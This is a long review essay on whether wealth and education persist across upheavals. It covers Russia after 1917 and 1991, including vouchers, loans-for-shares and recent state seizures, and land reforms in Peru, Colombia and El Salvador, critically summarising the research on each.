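Lankina and Libman also commissioned a family-level survey from the polling agency Levada, which asked roughly 1,600 Russians which estate their grandparents or great-grandparents had belonged to and what position their family had held in Soviet times. The results imply that 9% of people with meshchane ancestors had a parent who was a teacher, doctor, engineer or similar professional, compared with 4% of people from peasant, Cossack and other smaller estates. For civil servants the figures are 29% and 10%. Meshchane ancestry had no clear link with high state office, which fits Lankina's view that these families preferred skilled work to political careers.

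This is the most relevant evidence on who stayed at the top of society, but it relies on family memory. Everyone has eight great-grandparents, who may have come from different estates, and an educated family is probably more likely to know that one of them was a meshchanin. That alone would create some link between reported ancestry and occupation. People who claimed noble or clerical descent also reported more parents in high office, which is surprising given how harshly the Bolsheviks treated both groups. This may mean that successful families are readier to claim distinguished ancestors. Still, the answers have some basis in fact, since people were more likely to report meshchane ancestry in regions that had more meshchane in 1897, despite all the migration since.

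Lankina, Libman and Tertytchnaya (2025), in *State violence and target group adaptation*, found that despite persecution, the educated estates kept pursuing higher education and professional careers throughout the Soviet period, and did so more often in places with heavier repression. They suggest that repression may have drawn the victims closer together.

### The people who rose from below

Stephen Hanson (2024), in *Integrating Continuity and Change in the Study of Soviet Society*, finds Lankina's case for continuity largely convincing but thinks she underrates what changed. Stalin destroyed the old peasant society, and the new industrial cities gave millions of former peasants a chance to move up socially. The new political elite came partly from this group. Khrushchev, Brezhnev and Gorbachev all came from humble families and rose partly by joining campaigns to exceed production targets,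 which the Party used to find new leaders.

Both can be right, because an old elite can keep a large relative advantage while becoming a small minority in the occupations it once dominated. Suppose a tenth of families belong to the old middle class, and their children are twice as likely as anyone else's to enter a profession. Only 18% of professionals will then come from the old middle class.

Lankina concedes that she gave upward mobility too little space. She maintains that it was very limited for workers on collective farms, and that peasants were already becoming more literate and moving into towns before 1917. One reviewer suggested testing her argument directly by finding out what share of Soviet medical students in 1930, 1950, 1970 and 1990 came from the old educated estates and comparing them with students in France or Germany. Lankina agrees this would strengthen her case but thinks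 it close to impossible, because so many people lied about their origins. Those lies would also cause official statistics to exaggerate how many professionals came from the working class.

### Educated prisoners and the towns near the camps

The Gulag, the Soviet system of forced labour camps, offers a separate test of whether education survives persecution. Its inmates included ordinary criminals and "enemies of the people", a category that covered engineers, professors, artists and businessmen, as well as better-off peasants. According to an official report cited in a draft of *Enemies of the people* (Toews and Vézina, 2020), the Soviet authorities convicted about 3.8 million people of counter-revolutionary crimes between 1921 and 1953. They sent 2.4 million of them to camps, exiled 765,000 and executed 643,000. Many educated prisoners stayed in the nearest town after their release.

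Toews and Vézina used Soviet archives to calculate what share of each camp's prisoners were "enemies of the people" in 1939 and 1952, then looked at firms that now operate within 30 kilometres of the camps. They conclude in *Enemies of the People* (Toews and Vézina 2025) that areas near camps with a larger share of enemies are more prosperous today. Every area in the comparison had a camp, so the presence of a camp cannot explain the differences. *The Gulags and the intelligentsia* (American Economic Association 2025) puts the differences at 22% for wages, 14% for profits per employee and 46% for the brightness of lights at night, a common proxy for economic activity.

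The 2020 draft compared towns near a camp where 19% of prisoners were enemies, the average share, with towns near a camp where 47% were. It gave the same figure for wages, but 65% for profits and 58% for lights per head. The estimate for profits is evidently more sensitive to the details of the analysis than the one for wages.

The comparison is valid only if the authorities did not send educated prisoners to places that would have prospered anyway. Toews and Vézina found that neither a camp's economic activity nor favourable geography predicted its share of enemies. They also report in *Enemies of the People* (FREE Policy Briefs, 2021) that Soviet investment in railways, defence factories and universities was, if anything, lower where enemies were numerous. But Lankina and Libman cite evidence that the camp system deliberately used skilled prisoners in sensitive industries, so their placement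 may not have been entirely accidental.

In a 2016 household survey, people who said that their grandparents or other relatives had been political prisoners were better educated than others, and more likely to live near camps that had held many "enemies of the people". As with the Levada survey, the link with education may arise simply because educated people know more about their relatives. Many of the prisoners had also gained their education or position under Soviet rule, so their descendants are not necessarily heirs of the tsarist middle class. The study therefore supports the general claim that education outlasts persecution better than it supports the claim that the pre-1917 elite kept its place. It also does not suggest that the Gulag enriched Russia, because when a town gained an engineer, another place had lost one.

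### Property and education compared

There is strong evidence that the old elite lost its large properties, although no study has traced the losses family by family. For seven decades nobody in the Soviet Union could legally own an estate, a bank or a large factory, and Russia did not return them to the former owners' heirs after 1991. The share of income going to the richest also fell sharply after 1917. Some people kept modest property for a time. The 1937 census still recorded many people living on rent, and a large black market operated even under Stalin.

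There is moderately strong evidence that the middle of the old order kept some of its educational standing. The family histories, district figures and surveys have different weaknesses, but all support this conclusion. They are much less informative about the top, because more than a million people emigrated after the revolution, including many of the rich, and research inside Russia misses their descendants and any wealth they took abroad. Merchants and aristocrats who stayed often had well-known names, which made them easier targets than the meshchane.

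The share of the advantage that survived is unknown, even for the meshchane. China's schooling figures gave a rough persistence rate of 0.64 per generation, but a similar calculation for Russia would require the same measure of education for the same families before and after the revolution, and nobody has assembled that data.

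## Russia after 1991: from vouchers to concentrated ownership

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, large private fortunes barely existed in Russia. The state owned about three-quarters of the country's wealth, and in 1992 the new government began giving part of it away equally, with one voucher for every citizen. By 1996 the richest tenth of Russians received over 45% of all income, roughly double their share five years earlier.

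A high persistence rate cannot by itself explain why ownership became concentrated. If everyone starts at the average, everyone's relative advantage is 0 and stays 0 at any persistence rate. Something else had to separate the winners from the rest, and in Russia it was probably access to cash and to officials while inflation was wiping out most people's savings.

### Prices and savings

Soviet households kept most of their financial wealth in savings accounts. *From Soviets to Oligarchs* (Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman, 2017) puts household financial assets at 70–80% of a year's national income in 1990. Some of this was money people had been unable to spend because shops were short of goods, so it was worth less than official prices implied.

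On 1 January 1992 the government stopped fixing most prices. Prices rose by about 1,500% that year and 900% the next, and by 1996 they were nearly 5,000 times as high as in 1990. Ignoring interest, someone who had kept 10,000 roubles in the bank since 1990 could buy in 1996 about what 2 roubles had bought in 1990. People who held dollars, or who controlled goods they could sell abroad, were much better protected.

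Inflation also cut the incomes of the poor, because pensions and low wages did not keep up with prices. The share of income going to the poorer half of the population fell from about 30% in 1990–91 to under 10% in 1996. It then rose to 15% by 1998 and about 18% by 2015, so a good part of this loss faded, but people never recovered the savings they had lost to inflation.

### Vouchers

From late 1992 every Russian citizen, including children, could collect a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could exchange it for shares in a state company at auction, put it into an investment fund or sell it for cash. In principle a voucher was safer than a savings account because it could be exchanged for shares, which are claims on real assets and need not lose value when prices rise. But few people knew what a voucher was worth, and many needed money immediately.

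Novokmet and colleagues think that small groups bought up large numbers of vouchers cheaply amid the chaos. They did not trace the vouchers, so this is an interpretation, but such purchases could undo an equal distribution almost at once. Imagine a hundred people who each receive a voucher for shares that will eventually be worth 100, and who differ only in that one of them has 800 to spend. If 80 of the others sell their vouchers to that person for 10 each, the buyer ends up with 81% of the shares before anyone has earned a return.

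The starting distribution of ownership was also less equal than the distribution of vouchers. Workers and managers could buy shares in their own companies on favourable terms, so managers could use their Soviet positions to acquire property. *Putin's elite divides the spoils in Russia*, published by the Warsaw research institute OSW, mentions Vladimir Bezhanov, who managed part of a machine-tool plant in Ivanovo in Soviet times and later acquired the plant through privatization.

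Household financial assets did not recover as companies passed into private hands, which suggests that the vouchers did not spread share ownership widely. These assets amounted to only 20–30% of national income in the late 1990s. Even in 2008, after a ten-year stock market boom, they were worth little more than 70%, less than in 1990.

Housing probably stayed more widely spread than shares, because a family that sold its flat had to find somewhere else to live. From 1992 tenants could take ownership of their homes for free, though many waited years to do so. The value of private housing rose from less than 50% of national income in 1990 to about 200% in 2015, which made it the largest component of private wealth. The benefit was unequal, since a flat in Moscow was worth far more than one in a declining factory town.

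### Loans-for-shares

The government still held large stakes in the most valuable oil and metals companies. In 1995, short of money, it borrowed from a few Russian banks and pledged some of those stakes as security. When it did not repay the loans, the banks sold the shares, mostly to companies linked to themselves, in auctions they helped to run. In this way Vladimir Potanin's bank gained control of the metals producer Norilsk Nickel, and Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank gained control of the oil company Yukos.

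Ordinary citizens could not take part in these deals, known as loans-for-shares. The voucher scheme failed to create wide ownership, but some of the greatest fortunes came from companies that the state sold cheaply to insiders. Russia is therefore an imperfect test of whether an equal start lasts.

The new owners also had a strong interest in the 1996 presidential election, because a Communist victory could have undone the sales. Potanin was one of seven bankers who financed Boris Yeltsin's winning campaign. OSW's *The Kremlin's Loyal Praetorians* credits them with saving him from defeat.

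### Income inequality from 1905 to 2016

Official surveys miss most of the income at the top, so Novokmet and colleagues built their own estimates. They started with household surveys, which they judged reasonably accurate for the bottom 90%. They corrected the top tenth with tax tables, available since 2008, that count taxpayers in each income band, the highest being over 10 billion roubles a year. They then added income that escapes personal tax, such as profits that companies retain, and distributed it using wealth estimates based on the *Forbes* billionaire list.

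| Share of income | 1905 | Soviet period | 1996 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 10% | 45–50% | 20–25% | over 45% | 45.5% |
| Richest 1% | just under 20% | 4–5% | about 16% | 20.2% |
| Poorest 50% | – | about 30% (1990–91) | under 10% | 17% |

The recent figures are approximate because the tax tables record revenue before deductions and many employees never file a return. No tax tables existed for the 1990s, so the researchers projected the later corrections backwards. Leaked Moscow tax returns from 2004 give some support for corrections of this size, since they put the top tenth's share at over 50%, compared with about 30% in surveys.

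The figure for 1905 is weaker still, because it comes from tsarist officials' projections for an income tax that never came into force. Similar projections in France turned out to be considerably too low for top incomes when the country introduced its income tax, but other economists think the Russian projection was too high. The estimates suggest that income was very unequal both under the last tsar and after 1991, but they are too uncertain to show which period was more unequal.

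Income is also a poor measure of privilege in the Soviet Union, where senior officials had access to special shops and holiday resorts. Their roubles bought more than those of people who had to queue, so the gap between the Soviet elite and everyone else was wider than the income shares imply, and the rise in inequality after 1991 was somewhat smaller. Novokmet and colleagues could not quantify this, but they think the elite's living standards were probably well below those of the rich before 1917 or after 1991.

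Between 1989 and 2016, average income per adult rose by 41%, but it fell by 20% for the poorer half and rose by 429% for the top 1%. These figures compare income groups at two dates and don't track particular families.

Other countries left communism with less inequality. The top 1% receive about 10–14% of income in the Czech Republic, Poland and Hungary, and China, which privatized more gradually, is close to that range. The Czechs also gave citizens vouchers, so vouchers alone cannot explain the Russian outcome. Novokmet and colleagues put more weight on the speed of privatization and the disorder around it. They also point out that foreigners own many of Eastern Europe's large companies, so some of the richest owners are missing from those countries' figures. Unequal wages probably account for part of the gap too, but the Russian tax tables do not separate wages from profits.

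### How the largest fortunes grew

Inequality at the very top kept rising after the voucher program and the loans-for-shares auctions ended. The top 1% share of income rose from about 16% in 1996 to over 26% in 2008. Billionaires' recorded wealth in Russia was very small in the 1990s, but fluctuated between 25% and 40% of national income from 2005 to 2015, compared with 5% to 15% in the United States, Germany and France.

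Luck may explain a good deal of this apparent compounding. Oil prices and Russian share prices both rose steeply in the 2000s, which would have made any owner of an oil company much richer. The better evidence for compounding is political. In *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism*, Guriev and Rachinsky (2006) cite the argument that the oligarchs, Russia's most powerful business owners, had captured parts of federal and state politics. In another paper, quoted by Novokmet and colleagues, the same two economists write of "institutional economies of scale". Large owners could influence regulators, courts and legislatures in ways small owners could not, then use the resulting rules to acquire more.

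Moving money abroad was another way to keep what one had gained. From 1993 to 2015 Russia's trade surplus averaged almost 10% of national income a year. By 2015 the surpluses since 1990 added up to about 230% of national income, but the country's official net foreign assets were only about 25%. Foreign investors' profits on Russian assets explain part of the difference, and capital flight explains much of the rest. An exporter could, for example, declare a low price to customs and have the buyer pay the remainder into an account in Cyprus.

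Novokmet and colleagues estimated how much money left in this way by adding up the unexplained gaps in Russia's balance of payments and the transactions that its central bank classed as fictitious. Their main estimate is that Russians held offshore wealth worth about 85% of national income in 2015, with a range of 55% to 100%. That is about as much as the recorded financial assets that all Russian households held at home. Norway, which had comparable surpluses from oil and gas, put much of the money into a public fund instead.

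The main estimate of Russian offshore wealth assumes that money already abroad grew only as fast as the Russian economy. All of the increase relative to national income therefore comes from new outflows, so the estimate is not evidence that the hidden fortunes were compounding. If the owners earned more than that, the true total would be higher. Some of the money seems to have returned to Russia as "foreign" investment in Russian companies, which gave its owners more legal protection than they would have had as domestic investors.

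The top 1% share of income fell back after the financial crisis of 2008 and then settled at 20–22%. Wealth therefore probably did compound through politics, but this is visible for only about a decade. It is too early to know whether the fortunes will last across generations, because many of the people who made them are still alive.

### Former Soviet officials at the top

Much of the new political elite came from the nomenklatura, the holders of Soviet posts that required Communist Party approval. *Long Soviet shadows* (Snegovaya and Petrov, 2022) found that about 60% of leading figures under Vladimir Putin had nomenklatura origins, although the nomenklatura had made up only 1–3% of the Soviet population. Most of the links were to its middle and lower ranks rather than its leadership.

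According to *They are from the Soviet Union*, The Insider's summary of the research, the researchers selected the top 100 by formal position and by experts' views of who mattered. They counted people as nomenklatura if they or a parent had belonged to it. The results for 2010 and 2020 were nearly the same. People from the security services and law enforcement made up 30–37% of the sample, and this group mostly did not overlap with those who had nomenklatura ties.

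The definition covers both people who began their own careers under Soviet rule and people who qualify through their families. Most members of this elite were born in the 1950s and 1960s and had already begun official careers when the Soviet Union fell. A junior official in 1990 who became a minister in 2010 had kept a career through a change of regime, but had not necessarily inherited anything. The investigative outlet Proekt classed 46% of the staff of Putin's Presidential Administration as Soviet cadres. About a quarter of the staff had started their own careers under Soviet rule, which suggests that roughly a fifth qualified only through their families.

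The 1–3% figure is also a misleading benchmark because it covers the whole population, including collective farmers and pensioners. Ambitious Moscow graduates of the right age were far more likely to hold an approved post in 1990, since almost every senior job required approval. A comparison with people of the same age and education would probably still show an advantage, but a much smaller one than 60% against 1–3%.

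Proekt found that 58% of top officials descend from the nomenklatura. *The Truth About Kremlin Elite Nepotism Isn't So Simple*, an opinion article in The Moscow Times, disputes the idea of a hereditary Soviet aristocracy and argues that most of these descendants are children of factory directors, district bureaucrats or mid-ranking security officers. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, come from ordinary families. The article finds only one descendant of a major Soviet leader in Putin's administration, Anton Vaino, whose grandfather ran the Estonian Communist Party.

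Snegovaya and Petrov's finding about the middle and lower ranks largely fits this. The collapse removed the old men at the top of the Soviet system and let their subordinates move up. Those subordinates had no fortunes, but they had careers and contacts, much as educated families kept their schooling after 1917. Russia was also unusual in how many of them stayed in the elite. By one estimate that The Insider cites, former Party members made up 80% of the political elite in Russia in 1993, but less than a third in Poland and Hungary.

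### Seizures under Putin

The winners of the 1990s were not secure for long. Khodorkovsky topped the first list of Russian billionaires in the Russian edition of *Forbes* in 2004, but the authorities had already arrested him, according to Russia.Post. The state bankrupted his company, Yukos, and used its assets to build up state companies. Boris Berezovsky and Vladimir Gusinsky, two of the most powerful businessmen of the Yeltsin years, also lost their Russian fortunes. Most of the others kept their companies and stayed out of politics.

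Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, loyalty has offered less protection. In *From original sin to war expropriation*, Burkhardt, Richter and colleagues counted claims by the Prosecutor General's Office for assets worth 4.99 trillion roubles (€53.5 billion) from early 2022 to late 2025. They call this the largest redistribution of property in Russia since the 1990s. About 12% of the billionaires on the *Forbes* Russia lists for 2021–2023 had faced a seizure, an attempted seizure or a sale on non-market terms. That share may be somewhat too high, because they treated every sale of Russian assets after the invasion as involuntary.

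Prosecutors usually allege corruption, foreign residence or an illegal privatization. In May 2025 the Constitutional Court ruled that the time limit for challenging a privatization runs from when prosecutors discover a violation, rather than from the sale. According to OSW, this effectively removes the time limit. An owner who bought a factory in 1993 can therefore still lose it. OSW also reports that a court took only eight days to rule against the gold company of Konstantin Strukov, whom Putin had decorated.

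A few owners have escaped seizure. Andrey Melnichenko kept an energy company by donating an undisclosed sum to a charity. In 2024, a court ordered the seizure of the Bezhanov family's plant in Ivanovo. The family won on appeal, but the prosecutors and the state defence conglomerate Rostec refused to accept the result.

The largest seizure so far came in June 2026, when the state took assets worth 550 billion roubles linked to Vadim Moshkovich, an agricultural billionaire it had already jailed. NV's *No one is safe*, which relays reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, notes that he had met Putin at the Kremlin on the day of the invasion. But the total value of seized assets fell to 980 billion roubles in the first eight months of 2026, from about 2 trillion in the same period of 2025, according to figures from the law firm NSP in Kommersant's *Активы пошли другим путем* (2026). The article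 also reports a shift from challenges to privatization towards anti-corruption suits. In The Moscow Times' *Власти изъяли у собственников и национализировали компании еще на триллион рублей* (2026), an NSP partner attributes the decline to the state already controlling many of the largest targets.

These seizures have not made Russia noticeably more equal. Where private fortunes were involved, they mostly moved wealth from some rich owners to others. Leibniz IOS's *From Original Sin to War Expropriation* (2026), a summary from a German research institute involved in the study, says that over 90% of the assets the state resold went to state corporations and Putin's inner circle, particularly the Rotenberg and Kovalchuk families. The public budget gained little. Privatization revenue reached about 130 billion roubles in 2024, according to OSW, compared with total budget revenue of 36.6 trillion.

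Most of the very rich have also kept most of their money. Claims against billionaires up to 2025 and their involuntary sales come to about €45 billion. *Forbes* put the combined wealth of Russia's 155 billionaires at $695.5 billion in March 2026 (The Moscow Times, 2026), so these losses equal well under a tenth of that sum. According to Aris (2026), the total had almost doubled since the start of the war and now exceeded all household savings in term deposits. Part of the increase reflects a stronger rouble and a low starting point, since Russian share prices had just collapsed when *Forbes* drew up its 2022 list.

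Potanin was second on the 2026 list, with $29.7 billion. He has kept his advantage in wealth for more than thirty years since loans-for-shares, but has lost his political power. OSW judges that he and other surviving oligarchs of the 1990s, such as Roman Abramovich and Oleg Deripaska, have minimal influence over the Kremlin's decisions and keep their property only as long as the Kremlin allows. The state thus stopped them from using their wealth to gain political influence, which had helped them acquire more wealth, but let them keep most of what they had.

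### Officials' children

Putin's associates now have the political access that the oligarchs lost, and some are passing it on to their children. Dmitry Patrushev, a deputy prime minister, is the son of Putin's longtime security chief Nikolai Patrushev. Boris Kovalchuk, who heads the state audit office, is the son of Yuri Kovalchuk, whose family has been among the main buyers of seized companies. Pavel Fradkov became a deputy defence minister in 2024. His father was a senior Soviet trade official and later prime minister, so the family has held high office both before and after 1991.

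*How Putin Rules Russia's Nomenklatura* (Burkhardt, Guseva and colleagues, 2025) warns against overstating the importance of such dynasties. It covers about 700 deputy ministers and deputy agency heads between 2018 and 2024. In most years, 70–80% of new appointees came from another job in the federal executive, often one rung lower in the same ministry. This suggests that most officials rise through a bureaucracy rather than directly through a parent's influence, though it doesn't rule out family help earlier in their careers.

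Inherited office also depends on the ruler's favour. As defence minister, Sergei Shoigu gave relatives posts and business opportunities. After Putin removed him in 2024, his family's rise ended and several generals around him went to prison. Russia has no inheritance tax, so a billionaire's children can in principle inherit the whole fortune, but they too will need the goodwill of whoever is in power to keep it.

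## Land reform in Peru, Colombia and El Salvador

Russians could sell their privatization vouchers immediately. The Latin American governments that redistributed land between the 1960s and the 1980s tried to prevent quick sales, usually by placing former estate workers in cooperatives or by banning new owners from selling for years. Such rules stop the rich from buying the land back cheaply, but they also stop poor families from selling it to pay for a house in town or a child's education. Peru, Colombia and El Salvador set different rules, and their reforms affected recipients differently.

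### Peru's large estates

In 1961 the largest 1% of Peruvian landowners held 80% of private land. On many highland estates, Indigenous families worked the owner's fields in exchange for a small plot of their own and were not free to leave. Congress passed a land reform in 1964, but landowners' allies added so many amendments that it achieved almost nothing.

General Juan Velasco seized power in Peru in October 1968. In June 1969, his military government decreed that it would take holdings above 150 hectares, along with their machinery and livestock. Albertus (2015), in *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution under Autocracy*, counted about 15,000 properties expropriated between 1968 and 1980, covering 45% of the country's agricultural land. Espinoza and Escobal (2025), in *The impact of Peru's land reform on national agricultural productivity*, put the total at more than 10 million hectares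 and report that almost no large private estates were left by 1985.

Armies in Latin America had often protected landowners, but Peru's army under Velasco took their estates. Velasco's closest allies mostly came from poor provincial families. Landowners had long influenced the army's budget and training, and had used their newspapers and export businesses to pressure military rulers they disliked. Albertus argues that the officers took the estates to remove a rival that could help overthrow them, and to get land to hand out. They gave it mainly to the estates' existing workers, who were organized enough to cause trouble if left out. Landless labourers and Indigenous communities, who were poorer, got little. Fear of revolution does not explain the pattern well, because the government did not concentrate the reform in the areas where rebellion had been most likely.

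The officers gained a great deal of power, doubling the size of the armed forces and more than quintupling military funding. Velasco and his successor ruled for twelve years between them, whereas most Latin American autocrats since 1935 had lasted less than two. The reform therefore reduced inequality by giving estate workers land at the owners' expense, but it also shifted much of the landowners' political influence to another elite, the army.

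Albertus concludes that the reform destroyed the landed elite. His evidence is convincing for the estates, but it covers properties rather than families, so it does not show whether the owners' children later did well in business or the professions, as the grandchildren of China's landlords did.

### Peru's cooperatives

About 90% of the expropriated land went to cooperatives. Estate workers had to join, and the state kept the title and remained a co-owner until the cooperative paid off the mortgage on its land. In 1980 a newly elected government let members divide the land into family farms. By 1985 about three-quarters of the coastal cooperatives had done so, many after they ran into debt or their members fell out over work and profits.

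Espinoza and Escobal estimated the reform's effect on Peruvian farming by comparing Peru with a "synthetic" Peru, an average of other Latin American countries weighted to match the real Peru as closely as possible from 1961 to 1968. Between 1969 and 1985, output per farm worker was about 20% lower in the real Peru than in the synthetic one. Other parts of the Peruvian economy showed no such gap, so a general slump does not explain it.

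The estimate reflects more than the change of ownership, because the same government also held down food prices for city dwellers and took money out of agriculture to build up industry. Espinoza and Escobal blame both these policies and poor management within the cooperatives, and their method cannot separate the two. Eight years is also a short period for matching countries.

Albertus, Espinoza and Fort (2020), in *Land reform and human capital development*, found that the reform reduced schooling in the next generation, even though it removed large landowners, who had often kept their workers' children out of school. They compared age groups in places with more and less land reform. If, for example, younger people had three more years of schooling than older people where little land changed hands, but only two and a half more where a lot did, this method would attribute the half-year difference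 to the reform. It assumes that schooling would otherwise have risen equally in both places.

The likely reason is that land gave families work for their children and a reason to stay in the countryside. People more exposed to the reform were more likely to stay in rural areas and have their own children work on the farm, which lowered their incomes in the long run. Albertus and Popescu (2020), in *Does equalizing assets spur development?*, used geographic differences in how thoroughly officials carried out the reform, and found more poverty where officials had redistributed more land. They attribute this to people not moving away, insecure property rights and weaker political competition.

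Some evidence suggests that the reform made incomes more equal within districts for decades. In *Land Reform and Contemporary Distributional Beliefs*, Bohorquez, Condori and Deniard (2026) used household surveys from 2012 to 2019 and found less inequality in districts where the reform had been more extensive. Their method relied on how the military ran the reform: it had one office in each of twelve zones and redistributed more land in the department (a large administrative region) where the office stood.

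Their other main result casts doubt on this comparison. They found that people in reformed districts underestimate their rank in the national income distribution by an extra 0.134 deciles (tenths of the population) for every percentage point of land redistributed. At that rate, an extra 40 points of redistribution would make people place themselves more than five deciles too low, on top of the usual error, an implausibly large effect. Bohorquez and colleagues left out districts with more than 75,000 inhabitants, but the offices were in the most developed cities, so the departments around them may still have differed for reasons unrelated to land.

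### Colombia's individual plots

Colombia's elected government gave plots to individual families but reached far fewer of them. It expanded its land reform in 1968 and had begun more than 12,000 expropriations by 1970. Only about a tenth of the farms went to the land agency, because officials classed the others as productive or judges, many of them connected to landowners, reversed the decisions. The agency acquired most of its land through negotiated purchases. Fewer than 20,000 families received plots, in a country with almost a million landless farmers. Landowners kept their power, and in 1972 the next government agreed with them and the two main parties to stop expropriating. A law the following year effectively ended the redistribution.

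The reform changed the distribution of land little, but it left unusually good records of who applied for plots. Officials scored applicants, favouring poorer families and experienced farmers, then handed out plots from the highest score down until none were left. Applicants could not easily aim for the cutoff score, because officials set it only after working out how many plots the estate would yield.

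Galan's *Tied to the Land?* (2020) compares applicants just above and just below these cutoffs. He found files on 2,178 applicants from 1968 to 1970, used birth certificates to identify 1,094 of their children, and looked up both generations in government databases about forty years later. The table shows the estimated effect of scoring just above the cutoff, with the average for the whole group in brackets.

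| | Applicants | Their children |
|---|---|---|
| Household wealth index, 2006 | 0.2 standard deviations higher | 0.3 standard deviations higher |
| Earned more than the minimum wage, 2010 | 4 points more likely (3%) | 22 points more likely (17%) |
| Had moved to another municipality | 20 points more likely (50%) | 27 points more likely (70%) |
| Had moved to a large city | 11 points more likely (19%) | 22 points more likely (39%) |

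The children born after the reform also had about 1.5 more years of schooling, in a group that averaged only about five. The families who received land were more likely to leave it, although opponents of the reform had warned that it would tie a mass of poor farmers to tiny plots.

Galan argues that the land eased a credit constraint, letting families make worthwhile investments that they had been unable to borrow for. Moving to a city or keeping a child in school costs money before it raises wages, and few banks would lend to a sharecropper against a child's future earnings. The government intended each plot to produce two to three times an average rural household's income, and families could sell their plots after ten years. Up to 30% formally sold as soon as they were allowed to, and more may have done so informally. The gains also seem to be limited to families who moved to large cities,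 but this evidence is only suggestive because families chose whether to move, and those who did may already have been more ambitious.

The two-layer model predicts that a windfall does not help the recipients' children, and the Georgia land lottery fits that prediction. In Colombia a windfall probably did help them, because families could use land to fund education and a start in the city.

Galan also ranked all applicant families by wealth, including those far from the cutoff. For every ten percentile points a father ranked higher, his children ranked 4.8 points higher on average if he had received land and 6.0 points higher if he had not. The ranks of recipients' children therefore depended less on their fathers' ranks. Among fathers in the poorest quarter, recipients' children reached an average rank of 34, against 29 for the others. Recipients and non-recipients differed in other ways,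 so these figures, unlike the cutoff comparison, do not show that land caused the difference. They also cover only applicants, so the weaker link between fathers' and children's ranks does not mean that recipients caught up with landowners.

Galan describes the effect as growing across generations, since the wealth gap rose from 0.2 standard deviations among the parents to 0.3 among the children. That increase could easily be chance in a sample of this size. Even if it is real, it may reflect families converting land into schooling once, rather than an advantage that will keep compounding among the grandchildren.

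Galan's results also call for caution because he could find children for only 23% of applicants, probably those living closer to towns. Not everyone above the cutoff received land, and when he estimated the effect of actually receiving it, many results for children were no longer statistically significant. The unsuccessful applicants also had to leave the estates, so part of the gap may reflect harm to them rather than help to the recipients.

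The programme cost about $2,700 per family in 1970. Three-quarters of this went on acquiring the land, mostly by paying its former owners. Galan estimates that the increase in children's earnings covered only about a fifth of the total cost. He seems to count one child per family, although he traced more than two on average, so the true benefit may be higher.

### El Salvador's 500-hectare limit

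El Salvador's military government acted much faster. In March 1980 it summoned officials to a fake planning seminar, barred them from leaving their hotels, and sent them out overnight with soldiers to take over estates. It expropriated 469 properties, about a fifth of the country's farmland, and turned them into cooperatives for some 31,000 families. It owed the owners cash and thirty-year bonds, based on the property values they had declared for tax.

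About a fifth of the properties whose owners held just over the 500-hectare limit stayed in private hands. A second stage would have reached owners with more than 100 hectares, but the government cancelled it in 1982 after organized opposition. The reform therefore took land from the largest owners and left a substantial landowning class below them.

Montero compared properties on either side of the 500-hectare limit using the 2007 agricultural census. The share of land planted with sugar cane and coffee was 59 percentage points lower on the cooperatives, and the share planted with maize and beans was 42 points higher. The cooperatives had lower sugar and coffee yields but grew more maize per hectare. Montero argues that members vote to share the income from cash crops, which weakens the incentive to work hard on them, whereas a family benefits from its own work on maize because it can eat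 the crop or sell it privately.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the samples are small. The coffee estimate comes from only 37 properties, and the estimated drop in yield is larger than the average yield. It is also unclear whether the cooperatives were less productive overall. Their revenue per hectare was about 30% lower, but the margin of error runs from roughly 60% lower to 50% higher.

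Montero originally reported, wrongly, that cooperative workers also earned more and had more equal incomes than workers on private estates. In a 2023 comment on Montero, Anders Kjelsrud, Andreas Kotsadam and Ole Rogeberg found that three-quarters of the worker records were duplicates. Montero had also measured inequality among the surveyed workers at each property, but in 29% of cases there was only one worker, so inequality was zero by definition. Removing the duplicates and requiring at least five workers per property left only one observation above the limit.

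Montero (2023), in *Note on: Cooperative Property Rights and Development*, accepted the correction and tried a different comparison. In cantons (roughly, villages) where more land had belonged to owners above the limit, farm workers' incomes were more equal between 2008 and 2016, but not clearly higher on average. This is only a correlation, since those cantons may have differed in other ways. It remains unknown whether the cooperative members' children did better than other workers' children.

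### Why the results differ

| | Peru | Colombia | El Salvador |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 45% of farmland | Under 20,000 families | About 20% of farmland |
| Who held the land | Cooperatives, with the state as co-owner | Individual families | Cooperatives |
| Right to sell | Heavily restricted until 1980 | After ten years | Needs a two-thirds vote |
| Next generation | Less schooling where reform was more extensive | More schooling and higher earnings | Unknown |
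| Large landowners | Lost nearly all their estates | Kept most of their land | Only the largest lost land |

The right to sell is probably an important part of the answer. Colombian recipients could eventually sell their land and take the money to the city. Members of Peruvian cooperatives could not sell their share of the estate when they left, so the reform rewarded families for staying, and children who stayed had less use for school. Colombia also expanded its schools in the 1980s and 1990s, especially in towns, so families that moved could benefit more easily. In 2006, rural Colombians had about 3.5 fewer years of education than urban Colombians.

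Poor access to credit is a less convincing explanation for the cooperatives' problems, at least in El Salvador, where they can use their land as collateral. Montero found that cooperatives there were no less likely than private estates to apply for loans.

Galan followed individual families wherever they went, while much of the Peruvian research compares places. A reform that helped people to leave could look like a failure in a study of the places they left, because the most successful families would be gone. This makes Peru's findings on local poverty and inequality harder to compare with Colombia's. It probably does not explain Peru's schooling results, because people exposed to the reform there were more likely to stay in the countryside.

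The two reforms also differed in scale, so Galan's results do not show that a right to sell would have worked as well in Peru. Colombian cities could easily absorb a few thousand extra families, and those families made too few land sales to affect prices much. If Peru had given individual titles to half its farmland and most recipients had sold at once, prices would have fallen, and buyers with cash could have rebuilt large estates, much as insiders accumulated shares in Russia.

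### Were titles withheld to keep farmers dependent?

Albertus argues that governments often withhold full property rights from the people they give land to, in order to control them. Farmers without secure titles depend on officials for credit, supplies and permission to stay, so opposing the government is risky. On this view, Peru's officers expropriated land to weaken the landowners and withheld full ownership to keep the peasants loyal. The timing fits, since the cooperatives won the right to divide their land only after the return to democracy, when the new government gave in to peasant pressure.

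Governments may have restricted land sales or left farmers without titles for reasons other than political control. Lenders commonly keep a claim on a property until the borrower has paid for it, and Peru's cooperatives owed money on their land. Peru's government also wanted to keep large farms and their machinery together. Colombia's elected government banned sales for ten years because it wanted families to stay in the countryside, so a restriction on selling is not by itself a sign of political control. Registering thousands of small plots takes surveyors and money, and a government short of both would leave many farmers without titles even if it did not want to control them.

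The argument is also hard to reconcile with Albertus's claim that the officers distributed land to win support, since farmers would have valued the land more with a secure title. Both can be true if the officers thought that farmers would be grateful for the land but less reliable as supporters once they fully owned it.

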